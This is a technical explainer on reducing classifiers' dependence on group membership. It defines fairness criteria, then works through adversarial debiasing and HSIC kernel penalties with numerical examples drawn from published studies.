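# Adversarial debiasing, HSIC penalties and MMD penalties: reducing a classifier's dependence on group membership during training

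## What it means for a classifier to depend on group membership

Adversarial debiasing, HSIC penalties and MMD penalties are ways to train a classifier so that its predictions depend less on a person's group membership, such as sex, race or age band. Each adds a term to the training loss that grows with the dependence between the model's output and the group, but they measure that dependence differently. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network, the adversary, to guess the group. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, measures statistical dependence using kernels, which are functions that express how similar two values are. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, uses kernels to measure the distance between the groups' distributions of scores.

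A classifier uses the available facts about a case, X, to predict an outcome Y. In the simplest setting, Y is either 1 (the positive label, say a repaid loan) or 0. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* describes the usual two steps. The model first computes a score f(X), here a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the estimated chance of a positive label. A threshold t then turns the score into a decision Ŷ, which is 1 if f(X) > t and 0 otherwise. The relative harm of the two kinds of mistake determines the threshold. For example, a lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan will set it high.

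The sensitive attribute S is the group label that predictions should not depend on. A group's base rate, P(Y = 1 | S = a), is the share of its members whose true label is positive, and the base-rate gap is the difference between two groups' base rates.

Suppose a lender's model gives four loan applicants in group A scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four in group B scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean score is 0.65 in A and 0.35 in B, a gap of 0.30. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender accepts three applicants from A and one from B, so the acceptance rates are 0.75 and 0.25, a gap of 0.50. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether it is measured in scores or in decisions.

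### Three definitions of fairness

Each common definition of group fairness is a statement of independence. Two variables are independent, written ⊥, when knowing one gives no information about the other.

Demographic parity requires Ŷ ⊥ S. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision this means equal acceptance rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the two sides, 0.50 in the example.

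Equalized odds requires Ŷ ⊥ S | Y, that is, independence among people who share the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires the true positive rate (the case y = 1) and the false positive rate (the case y = 0) to be equal across groups. Here, these rates are the shares of deserving and undeserving applicants, respectively, whom the lender accepts. Equal opportunity requires only the true positive rate to be equal. The eight applicants have no true labels, so they can illustrate demographic parity but not equalized odds or equal opportunity.

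In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. First, a firm can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice when the firm has little data on one group. Second, a perfect predictor accepts each group at its base rate, so it violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ, but it always satisfies equalized odds.

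The weakness of equalized odds is that it treats Y as correct. *Classification* points out that if the recorded outcomes reflect past injustice, equal error rates measured against them achieve little. This particular objection does not apply to demographic parity, which does not use Y.

Demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict when base rates differ, so anyone who trains a useful classifier against dependence has to choose which kind to remove. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. A group with base rate p then has an acceptance rate of 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the acceptance rates are 0.56 and 0.38. In general, the parity gap equals the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. It is zero only if the base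 rates are equal or the true and false positive rates are equal, in which case the predictions carry no information about the label within either group.

### Why deleting the group column fails

Withholding S from the model, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, fails because other inputs carry the same information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), by Sharma at the lender Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. Some inputs, like the names on a résumé, are proxies on their own. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that others, like the pages in a browsing history, work only in combination. A visit to one website may only slightly shift the odds that a visitor is a woman, but a few hundred such visits together allow an accurate guess. A model that used S can therefore learn nearly the same function from the remaining inputs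 once S is removed.

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) gives a small artificial example. Each person has a group label r, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a hidden quality that is normally distributed around r, so group 1 has more of it on average. The input u is a noisy measurement of this quality, and the outcome is positive when a separate noisy measurement exceeds zero. Logistic regression on u and r gives roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A model that used only u would still depend on the group, because u averages one unit more in group 1. Training for demographic parity instead gave a model close to σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). Its negative weight on r cancels the average difference in u, so its output does not depend on the group even though it uses r.

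Some real data sets behave similarly. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, a benchmark of training-time fairness methods, trained ordinary classifiers on inputs defined to exclude the sensitive attribute. On Adult, a census data set used to predict a person's income bracket, the positive rates of men and women still differed by 16.67 percentage points. Photographs have no group column to delete, and a model that predicted whether annotators had labelled a celebrity's face attractive showed a gender gap of 52.39 points. On a census task about mobility, the gap was only 0.18 points. Such gaps show that predictions depend on group membership but not why, because even a model that got every label right would show a gap wherever the groups' base rates differ.

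Lenders also delete variables that act as proxies for S. Sharma cites interviews in which practitioners described green, yellow and red lists of variables. But measures such as correlation average over the whole population, so they can miss a proxy that identifies only some members of a group, such as a yes-or-no input that is "yes" for those members and for nobody else. Charpentier (2022) observes in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* that each deletion also removes useful information about Y, and adds that an organisation that never records S cannot properly measure the disparity, let alone correct it.

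### Decision, score and internal representation

A neural network does not pass straight from X to a score. It first converts the input into an internal representation Z, a list of numbers from which its last layers compute the score. The whole path is a chain:

X → Z → f(X) → Ŷ

Dependence on S can exist at each stage, and the stages obey a rule from information theory, the data processing inequality. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, paraphrase it as saying that processing cannot increase discriminating information. Write I for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, which is zero exactly when the two are independent. Then

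I(Ŷ; S) ≤ I(f(X); S) ≤ I(Z; S)

If the representation is independent of the group S, then every score computed from it is also independent of S, as is every decision made by applying a single threshold to such a score. Likewise, if the representation is independent of S within each true label, these scores and decisions are too, so the decisions satisfy equalized odds. Both results assume that no later stage takes S as an input. Group-specific thresholds, a common form of post-processing, do use S and can create or remove dependence in the final decisions.

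Nothing follows in the other direction. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, give a case with four people. Two in one group score 0.35 and 0.55; two in the other score 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5 each group has one acceptance and the gap is zero. At 0.6 the gap is one half (the paper misprints it as 0.67). The eight loan applicants show the same sensitivity to the threshold:

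| Threshold | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |

Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the gap in acceptance rates is 0.30, the same as the gap in mean scores. The two are equal because group A's acceptance rate is never the lower one. If each group has the higher rate at some thresholds, the differences partly cancel in the mean scores, so the gap in means can be smaller than the average gap in acceptance rates. It can even be zero when the score clearly depends on group membership. In another example from *Retiring ΔDP*, the first group has four people who score 0.4 and one who scores 0.9, and the second has six people who score 0.5. Both means are 0.5, but a threshold of 0.45 accepts one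 in five people from the first group and everyone from the second.

A score can likewise be independent of S while the representation is not. For example, Z might consist of two numbers, the group label and a number independent of it. If the last layer gives the label a weight of zero, the score does not depend on the group, but anyone who obtains Z can still read the group from it.

Which stage matters depends on how the classifier will be used. If the threshold is fixed, it is enough for the decision to be independent of group membership. The score is often the safer target because the threshold may move, for example when a college admits a different number of students or a bank tightens its lending. The representation matters when other people will train new models on it. In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) object to penalties on predictions because these do not directly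 shape the underlying representation. Requiring the representation Z to be independent of group membership is stricter, though, since it also removes group information that the last layer would have ignored.

### The common training objective

Ordinary training searches for the model parameters θ that minimize a task loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the true labels. Training with a dependence penalty minimizes a sum, which Charpentier writes in essentially this form:

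minimize over θ: task loss(θ) + λ × D(f(X), S)

Training minimizes the task loss plus λD, where D is the dependence penalty and λ is its weight. Suppose an accurate model has a task loss of 0.40 and a penalty of 0.30, while a model that depends less on S has a task loss of 0.50 and a penalty of 0.05. With λ = 0.2 the totals are 0.46 and 0.51, so the accurate model has the lower total. With λ = 1 they are 0.70 and 0.55, so the less dependent model does. The two totals are equal at λ = 0.4. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and a very large λ pushes the model towards giving everyone the same score, which is independent of S but useless. To aim for equalized odds, one computes D separately for people with Y = 0 and people with Y = 1 and adds both terms. Keeping only the Y = 1 term targets equal opportunity. Replacing f(X) with Z applies the penalty to the representation.

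This approach is called in-processing. The alternatives are pre-processing, which changes the data before training, for example by reweighting the records or by shifting each input so that its distribution matches across groups, and post-processing, which changes the trained model's decisions but not the model itself. According to *Classification*, intervening during training can give the most useful classifier, because accuracy and independence are optimized together. However, it requires access to the raw data and the training pipeline, which a bank that buys its scores from a vendor doesn't have.

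The penalty requires group labels for the people in the training data, but not for the people the finished model is used on, provided S is not among the inputs. This is useful where the law or the application form keeps the label out of individual decisions. Leaving S out also restricts what the model can do. In Zhang and colleagues' artificial example, once r is removed from the inputs, no score that rises steadily with u can be independent of the group.

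Even the group labels needed for training may be hard to get. Lenders in the United States usually have to infer race from surname and address, and *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that independence from the most probable group does not guarantee independence from the true group. Suppose four neighbourhoods of 100 people each are 90, 60, 40 and 10 percent group A, and everyone else belongs to group B. The best guess puts everyone in the first two neighbourhoods in A and everyone in the other two in B. A lender that accepts everyone in the 90 and 40 percent neighbourhoods, and nobody else, accepts half of each guessed group. But it accepts 130 of the 200 true members of A (65%) and only 70 of the 200 true members of B (35%).

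The objective still needs a choice of D. Correlation is the simplest candidate, but with two groups, the correlation between score and group label is zero whenever the mean scores are equal. It would therefore miss the dependence among the eleven people above, where both groups have a mean score of 0.5. An adversary, HSIC and MMD can all, in principle, detect differences between the groups even when the means are equal.

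## The case for an adversary network

An adversary measures dependence by predicting people's groups from the classifier's scores. If it predicts better with the scores than without them, the scores depend on group membership. In the eleven-person example, where both groups have a mean score of 0.5, an adversary could predict everyone's group correctly, because everyone who scores exactly 0.5 belongs to the second group. Adversarial debiasing trains the adversary alongside the classifier and adjusts the classifier to make those predictions worse.

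Advocates value the method mainly for its generality. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same procedure works for any model trained with gradients, the rates at which a loss changes with each of the model's weights. It can target demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity, with only small changes to what the adversary receives. The sensitive attribute S can be a category such as sex or a quantity such as age, for which the adversary is a regression model. Users don't have to specify the form of the dependence in advance, because a flexible adversary can use any difference between the groups that helps it predict S. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, describe the adversary as an "adaptive measure of dependence".

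### From domain adaptation to fairness

The technique came to fairness from domain adaptation, the problem of training a model on one source of data, such as computer-generated images, and using it on another, such as photographs. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues attached a second classifier to a network's internal representation Z and trained it to predict which source each example came from. They trained the layers that compute Z to make the source hard to predict while keeping Z useful for the main task.

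*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer, which lets both kinds of training run at once. The layer sits between Z and the second classifier. In the forward pass, it leaves Z unchanged. In the backward pass, which computes how each weight affects the loss, it multiplies the gradient by −λ. The second classifier therefore learns to reduce its loss as usual, while the layers that produce Z change in the direction that increases it.

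Suppose raising one weight in those layers slightly would lower the task loss by 3 units and the second classifier's loss by 2. Ordinary training on the two losses together would raise the weight, since both would fall. With gradient reversal, these layers are trained to minimize the task loss minus λ times the second classifier's loss, and raising the weight would change that quantity by −3 + 2λ. At λ = 1 the change is −1, so training still raises the weight. At λ = 2 it is +1, so training lowers the weight and gives up some accuracy to remove information about the source.

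Edwards and Storkey replaced the data source with a sensitive attribute and aimed for demographic parity. They alternated training steps between the adversary and the rest of the network, and found that the two had to stay in balance. The network gets weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor.

In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed that the adversary's training data determines which definition of fairness the method targets. Training the adversary on people from both classes (Y = 0 and Y = 1) pushes the classifier towards demographic parity, while training it only on people with Y = 1 pushes the classifier towards equal opportunity. Their experiments on the Adult census data also suggested that the adversary needs few group labels. In most cases,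 500 people of known sex, or 1.5% of the training data, were enough to significantly affect the fairness measures. The sample's composition mattered more than its size, as equal numbers of men and women gave larger and more stable improvements than a sample with 67% men, the proportion in the full data set.

### Attaching the adversary to the representation or the output

All of these adversaries receive the representation Z, whereas the one used by Zhang and colleagues receives the classifier's output. Removing group information from Z would give a stronger guarantee because, by the data processing inequality, it would also remove that information from every score computed from Z alone.

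Madras, Creager and colleagues quantify that guarantee in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018). They imagine a data owner who sells representations to firms that may not care about fairness, or may even want to discriminate. The owner wants a limit on the parity gap of any classifier a buyer could build.

The best possible adversary's rating is an upper limit on the parity gap of every classifier that uses only Z. An adversary's rating is the share of group A that it identifies correctly, plus the share of group B, minus one. An adversary that ignores its input gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. Any classifier can serve as an adversary if its acceptances are treated as guesses of "A" and its rejections as guesses of "B". The lender with a threshold of 0.5 accepts three of the four applicants in A and rejects three of the four in B, so its rating is 0.75 + 0.75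 − 1 = 0.50, which equals its parity gap. The best adversary must rate at least as high as any such classifier, so if it gets 0.1, no buyer can produce a gap above 0.1. A similar limit holds for equalized odds when the adversary also receives the true label.

By the same reasoning, if an adversary receives only the final decision, its best rating equals the parity gap of that one classifier. Training against it then amounts to adding the gap to the loss, as Madras and colleagues observe, and no longer gives any assurance about other classifiers built on Z.

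They tested the difference on insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the sensitive attribute. They first trained representations with an adversary in one position or the other. They then trained new classifiers on those representations, with no fairness penalty, to predict ten medical conditions. Their results give these averages for the equalized-odds gap, measured as the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates:

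| Method | Average equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier on the original data | 0.26 |
| Adversary on the output | 0.25 |
| Adversary on the representation | 0.16 |

The adversary on the output achieved almost nothing here, but the test measured predictions that it had never received. When the classifier's own scores are the final product, an adversary on the output has a practical advantage. Its only input is one number per person, so it can be a simple model that is easy to train. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a simple adversary can be enough even for a complex classifier, at least when the label and the sensitive attribute are both categorical.

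### How the training works

Zhang and colleagues' method has two models. The classifier has weights W and a task loss L_P. The adversary has weights U and a loss L_A, which is high when its guesses are poor. The adversary's inputs and training examples depend on the chosen definition of fairness:

| Target | The adversary receives | Its training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | the score f(X) | everyone |
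| Equalized odds | the score f(X) and the true label Y | everyone |
| Equal opportunity | the score f(X) | people with Y = 1 |

The adversary receives the classifier's score because the decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and has no useful gradient. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, Y. When base rates differ between groups, Y alone helps predict the group, and the classifier can't change that. It can only change how much the score adds to the prediction. Raising the adversary's loss therefore removes dependence between score and group among people with the same true label, but not the dependence that comes from different base rates.

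At each training step, the adversary's weights move in the direction that lowers L_A. The classifier's update is more complicated. Write g for the gradient of the task loss L_P with respect to W, and h for the gradient of the adversary's loss L_A with respect to W. The classifier's weights then move in the direction opposite to

g − proj_h g − αh

The first term is the ordinary training gradient, g. The middle term, proj_h g = (g·h / ‖h‖²)h, is the part of g that lies along h. Subtracting it removes the part of the ordinary training update that would change the adversary's loss. The last term increases the adversary's loss, and its weight α has the same role as the penalty weight λ.

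A classifier with two weights shows why the projection is useful. Let g = (2, 3), h = (1, 0) and α = 1. Without the projection, the expression is (2, 3) − (1, 0) = (1, 3). A small step of size η in the opposite direction lowers the task loss by about 11η, but it also lowers the adversary's loss by η, so the classifier reveals more about group membership despite the penalty. The projection of g onto h is (2, 0), and subtracting it gives (−1, 3). The step now raises the adversary's loss by η and still lowers the task loss by 7η.

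The same holds in general. Because g − proj_h g is perpendicular to h, a small step raises the adversary's loss by about ηα‖h‖², whatever the task gradient is. Without the projection, the step lowers that loss whenever g·h exceeds α‖h‖². The last term is necessary because with α = 0 nothing in the update would push the adversary's loss up, and the randomness of training on small batches would probably end up lowering it. The projection also has a drawback, since it discards the part of g along h even when that part would have raised the adversary's loss.

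### What a perfect adversary would guarantee

If the best possible adversary predicts the group no better with the scores than without them, the scores are independent of the group. The proof uses entropy, which measures uncertainty. Suppose the group S is categorical and the adversary turns each score into a probability q for each group. Its loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −log q for the person's true group. An adversary that doesn't use the score does best by outputting each group's share of the population, and its loss is then the entropy H(S). With base-2 logarithms, this is 1 bit for two groups of equal size.

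Now consider people with a particular score. The adversary's average loss for them is lowest when q matches the true shares of the groups among them. Any other q adds an amount known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is never negative. Averaging over all scores gives

L_A = H(S | f(X)) + E[KL(true shares, q)] ≥ H(S | f(X))

where H(S | f(X)) is the uncertainty about the group that remains once the score is known. The best possible adversary therefore has a loss of exactly H(S | f(X)). If that loss equals H(S), knowing the score leaves the uncertainty about the group unchanged, which happens only when f(X) and S are independent. The decisions then satisfy demographic parity at every threshold. The argument for equalized odds is the same, except that the adversary also receives Y and the loss to reach is H(S | Y).

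This proof concerns a point that training may never reach. In a separate proposition, Zhang and colleagues describe conditions under which it would:

- L_A is convex in the adversary's weights U, which means that it is bowl-shaped and has no false low points.
- L_A is concave in the classifier's weights W, so it has no false high points.
- Some weights W₀ make the classifier give everyone the same output, and some weights U₀ make the adversary ignore that output and guess as well as it can without it.
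- Both models converge, to weights W\* and U\*.

Since the adversary has converged, switching to U₀, which ignores the classifier's output, cannot lower its loss, so L_A(W\*, U\*) ≤ L_A(W\*, U₀). Since the classifier has converged while pushing that loss up, switching to W₀, which makes the output constant, cannot raise it, so L_A(W\*, U\*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U\*). No adversary has a lower loss than U₀ when the output is constant, so L_A(W₀, U\*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U₀). Because U₀ ignores the output, L_A(W₀, U₀) = L_A(W\*, U₀). Together these give L_A(W\*, U\*) = L_A(W\*, U₀), so using the output does not lower the adversary's loss.

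Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote that most uses of neural networks do not meet these assumptions. An adversary with hidden layers has a non-convex loss, so its training can stop at a poor solution. The proof also needs L_A to be concave in W, but even when both models are simple logistic regressions, L_A is convex in W if the adversary receives the classifier's output before σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. Training may also fail to converge, because the classifier can shift its scores until the adversary's current predictions are wrong, after which the adversary reverses its predictions and the cycle starts again. Zhang and colleagues call the method "hard to get right" and report that poor settings make it diverge quickly.

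### The penalty as an estimate of mutual information

The mutual information between score and group is the reduction in uncertainty about the group that comes from knowing the score:

I(f(X); S) = H(S) − H(S | f(X))

The best possible adversary has loss H(S | f(X)), so H(S) − L_A estimates the mutual information between f(X) and S. Because H(S) depends only on the data, raising the adversary's loss L_A lowers this estimate. Apart from the projection, adversarial debiasing therefore fits the common training objective, with D = H(S) − L_A.

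In the running example, the groups are of equal size, so the uncertainty about an applicant's group is 1 bit before the decision is known. Three of the four accepted applicants belong to A, as does one of the four rejected. The best adversary gives an accepted applicant a 75% chance of belonging to A and a rejected one a 25% chance. Its loss is

−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 = 0.81 bits

The decision carries 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits about the group. If the adversary had learned less and gave chances of 60% and 40%, its loss would be 0.88 bits and the estimate would be 0.12 bits. Apart from sampling error, the estimate can only be too low, because no adversary can have a lower loss than the best one. A low penalty can therefore mean that the dependence is small or that the adversary is weak.

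Group sizes also affect the estimate. When cross-entropy is averaged over everyone, a small group contributes little to the adversary's loss. Madras and colleagues warn that this can misdirect the adversary when the data are unbalanced, so they average its error within each group instead. Beutel and colleagues got better results with equal numbers of men and women, which is consistent with this. In *FairITR*, a method for fair treatment decisions, Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) also write the adversary's objective as a separate average for each group. They show that the best adversary then measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' distributions, which is the mutual information in a population with groups of equal size.

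Mutual information is a peculiar fairness measure because it reflects how well scores identify groups, however close together the scores are. If everyone in A scored 0.51 and everyone in B scored 0.50, the score would provide a full bit of information about the group, although nearly every threshold would produce the same decision for both groups. Moving the scores closer together would not reduce the mutual information until they were equal.

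### A toy model and the census data

In Zhang and colleagues' artificial example, the classifier trained for demographic parity, σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6), gives different scores to people with the same measurement u. At u = 1, a member of group 1 scores 0.65 and a member of group 0 scores 0.77, because the group label r has a negative weight.

This matters wherever the law restricts the use of group labels. Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022), in *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*, note that the European Union bars insurers from using gender to set premiums. An insurer there could not use a model with gender as an input, even if the premiums were independent of gender. If the insurer used gender labels only to train the adversary, a classifier with many inputs might learn a proxy for gender and put the negative weight on that.

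The main test on real data used the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Zhang and colleagues aimed for equalized odds between men and women. Their classifier was a logistic regression, and the adversary was only slightly more complex. They increased α as training went on, because models trained without this adjustment often ended up closer to demographic parity. Overall accuracy on 16,281 test cases fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The counts of right and wrong predictions that they published also give the accuracy for each sex:

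| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

The gap in false positive rates shrank from 6.7 to 0.5 percentage points, and the gap in false negative rates from 8.2 to 1.1. Neither remaining gap is statistically significant, but the test set has only 590 women with high incomes, so even a four-point gap in false negative rates would not have been significant. The comparison also uses only one training run with the adversary and one without, so it doesn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

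The gap in positive predictions between men and women fell from 17.2 to 10.0 percentage points. A gap remained because the base rates differ, at 30% for men and 11% for women.

Women make up a third of the test set but account for 191 of the 249 additional errors. Nearly all of the change for women is in false positives (women wrongly predicted to have high incomes), which rose from 120 to 313. Among men, false positives fell by 164, but the model missed 222 more high earners. If a high predicted income led to a loan, the creditworthy applicants who lost loans because of this change would mostly be men, even though accuracy fell more for women.

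### Continuous attributes

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on a continuous attribute. Their model used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, to complete analogies such as "he is to she as doctor is to what?" The sensitive attribute was the position of the correct answer along a direction that separates male from female words. Before debiasing, the closest answers were "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée". Afterwards they were "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". "Nurse" stayed first because it is the nearest word to "doctor" in these embeddings.

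The adversary in this experiment was linear, so it could only detect linear relationships. With a continuous attribute, even a flexible adversary can miss strong dependence if it predicts only the attribute's average at each score. Suppose people aged 20, 50 and 80 have scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. The average age is 50 both for those who score 0.8 and for those who score 0.2, so the adversary will predict 50 for everyone, even though the score depends on age.

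Grari and colleagues discuss a measure that avoids this problem, the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi maximal correlation. It is the highest correlation that any transformations of the two variables can produce, and it is zero only when the variables are independent. In the example, replacing age with its distance from 50 gives 30, 0 and 30, which correlates perfectly with the score. The measure is hard to compute because there are infinitely many possible transformations to search.

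### Recent uses

The method has since spread beyond classifiers that make decisions about people. Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, apply it to predictions that serve as data in later statistical work. For example, researchers may use a model to estimate forest cover from satellite images and then regress it on distance from roads. If the model overestimates forest far from roads and underestimates it nearby, the regression will exaggerate the relationship. The resulting bias is Cov(ν, R) / Var(R), where ν is the prediction error and R is the distance from roads.

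Here, distance from a road replaces the sensitive attribute, and the adversary is trained to detect a relationship between that distance and the prediction errors. A linear adversary is enough, since only a linear relationship biases a linear regression. In a simulation where roads had no effect on forest cover, an ordinary model's predictions gave a significant negative estimate of the effect, while estimates from the adversarial models centred on zero. On labelled locations in West Africa, the ordinary model overstated the relationship between roads and forest, and the adversarial model recovered the estimate from the true labels.

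Estimating the bias on a labelled sample and subtracting it from the regression result is simpler and also did well. It worked better than the adversary in the simulation when labels were few, although the adversary gave more precise estimates on the real data. Sanford and colleagues also found that a single adversarial run sometimes gave an estimate further from the truth than an ordinary model or the hand-labelled data alone.

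Some recent designs combine an adversary with a simpler penalty. In *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026) use an adversary on the representation to protect privacy by making the sensitive attribute hard to recover. They also penalize the difference in mean scores between groups to promote demographic parity.

*FairITR* uses both an adversary and a covariance penalty to promote fairness in rules that choose a treatment for each person, such as a drug or a marketing email. The adversary acts on the network's last hidden layer, while the penalty limits the covariance between the network's output and the sensitive attribute. For two groups, this covariance is proportional to the difference in mean outputs. Chen and colleagues added the penalty as a safeguard because adversarial training can be unstable.

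One test of *FairITR* used a trial in which a retailer randomly assigned 64,000 customers to one of three email strategies. The sensitive attribute was whether the customer had bought women's merchandise in the previous year. Disparity ranged from 0, when both groups receive each strategy equally often, to 1, when they never receive the same one. The rule for choosing each customer's strategy that had the highest estimated rate of website visits, 18.40%, had a disparity of 0.50. *FairITR* reduced the disparity to 0.05 with a visit rate of 18.31%. An earlier method that also uses an adversary, but learns the representation and the rule in separate stages, reduced it to 0.03 with a visit rate of 18.25%.

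Removing either the adversary or the covariance penalty increased the disparity on this data set and on a stroke trial. In the email trial, disparity fell steadily as the covariance penalty's weight rose, but it generally grew again once the adversary's weight passed 0.05.

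## The case for an HSIC penalty

HSIC measures dependence with a formula instead of a second network. The formula takes the scores and group labels of a batch of people and returns a number that grows with the dependence between them. This number is D in the common training objective. The classifier then has one fixed quantity to minimize, with no adversary that must be kept in balance or that can reverse its predictions. The extra computation is modest. Shkabrii and colleagues found that *FairSplit*, which uses HSIC, took 17% to 22% longer to train than an ordinary classifier.

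HSIC also covers many kinds of sensitive attribute with one formula. It needs only a measure of how similar two people's attributes are, so S can be a group label with two values or ten, a quantity such as age, or several attributes at once.

### Kernels and the cross-covariance operator

The linear kernel multiplies two values, k(a, b) = ab. The Gaussian kernel is

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²)

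It equals 1 when a and b are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth σ.

Every kernel also corresponds to a list of features, which are functions of a single value. Multiplying each feature of a by the same feature of b and adding the products gives k(a, b). The linear kernel has one feature, the value itself. The kernel ab + a²b² has two, the value and its square. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many, one for each power of the value, all multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the value moves away from zero.

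The cross-covariance operator can be pictured as a table with a row for each feature of the score and a column for each feature of the sensitive attribute. Each cell holds the covariance between the two features. HSIC is the sum of the squared entries, so it is zero only if no feature of the score covaries with any feature of the attribute. The table may be infinite, but the kernels give the sum without writing out the features. Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced the measure in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*.

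### The estimate for eight applicants

For n people, the usual estimate is

HSIC = tr(KHLH) / n²

K is an n × n matrix that holds the kernel value for every pair of scores, and L does the same for the sensitive attributes. H is the centering matrix, which has 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Multiplying L by H on both sides subtracts the row and column averages. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which here equals the sum of the products of matching entries in K and HLH. Some papers divide by (n − 1)² instead of n².

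For the eight loan applicants, we use linear kernels and set S to 1 in group A and 0 in group B. The entry of K for the applicants who scored 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.72. L is 1 for two members of A and 0 for every other pair. After centering, HLH is 0.25 for two people in the same group and −0.25 for two people in different groups. The trace therefore adds up the entries of K within groups, subtracts those between groups, and divides by four.

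The scores in A sum to 2.6 and those in B to 1.4. The entries of K sum to 2.6² = 6.76 within A, 1.4² = 1.96 within B, and 2 × 2.6 × 1.4 = 7.28 between the groups. The trace is 0.25 × (6.76 + 1.96 − 7.28) = 0.36, and dividing by 64 gives an HSIC of 0.0056.

With linear kernels, the table has only one cell, so HSIC is the square of the covariance between the score and S. The average of score times S is 2.6/8 = 0.325, and the product of their averages is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The covariance is therefore 0.075, and HSIC is about 0.0056.

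The gradient of HSIC with respect to each score is 0.0094 for members of A and -0.0094 for members of B. The penalty therefore pushes every score in A down and every score in B up by equal amounts until the group means are equal.

Unlike mutual information, HSIC depends on how far apart the scores are. If everyone in A scored 0.51 and everyone in B scored 0.50, the linear HSIC would be only 0.000006. This dependence on distance suits a penalty on final scores, but a low HSIC is less reassuring for a representation, because a later layer can multiply a small difference by a large weight.

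### What a linear kernel misses

Suppose four people in one group score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and all four in the other score 0.5. Both means are 0.5, so the covariance between score and S is zero, and so is the linear HSIC. But a threshold of 0.6 accepts half of the first group and nobody from the second.

The kernel ab + a²b² detects this difference because its second feature is the squared score. The squared scores average 0.41 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, which gives a covariance of 0.04 with S and an HSIC of 0.04² = 0.0016. This kernel misses any other difference between groups that have the same mean and the same mean square. The Gaussian kernel's features include every power of the score, and it is characteristic because two distributions of scores between 0 and 1 can match on all of those features only if they are identical.

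With a bandwidth of 0.4, the Gaussian kernel gives an average similarity of 0.57 within the first group, counting each person's similarity to themselves. The average is 1 within the second group, where all the scores are equal, and 0.61 between the groups. HSIC is then (0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61) / 16 = 0.022. For two groups, HSIC is proportional to the square of the MMD.

### Many groups and continuous attributes

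With more than two groups, each group gets its own column of ones and zeros. The linear HSIC is then the sum of the squared covariances between the score and each column. Applied to two groups, this sum counts the same squared covariance twice, so the HSIC for the eight applicants would be 0.0113.

A continuous attribute needs a suitable kernel. In the earlier example, people aged 20, 50 and 80 score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. With equal numbers of people at each age, age and score have zero covariance, so linear kernels give an HSIC of zero. Replacing only the age kernel with a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 30 years gives an HSIC of 0.0063.

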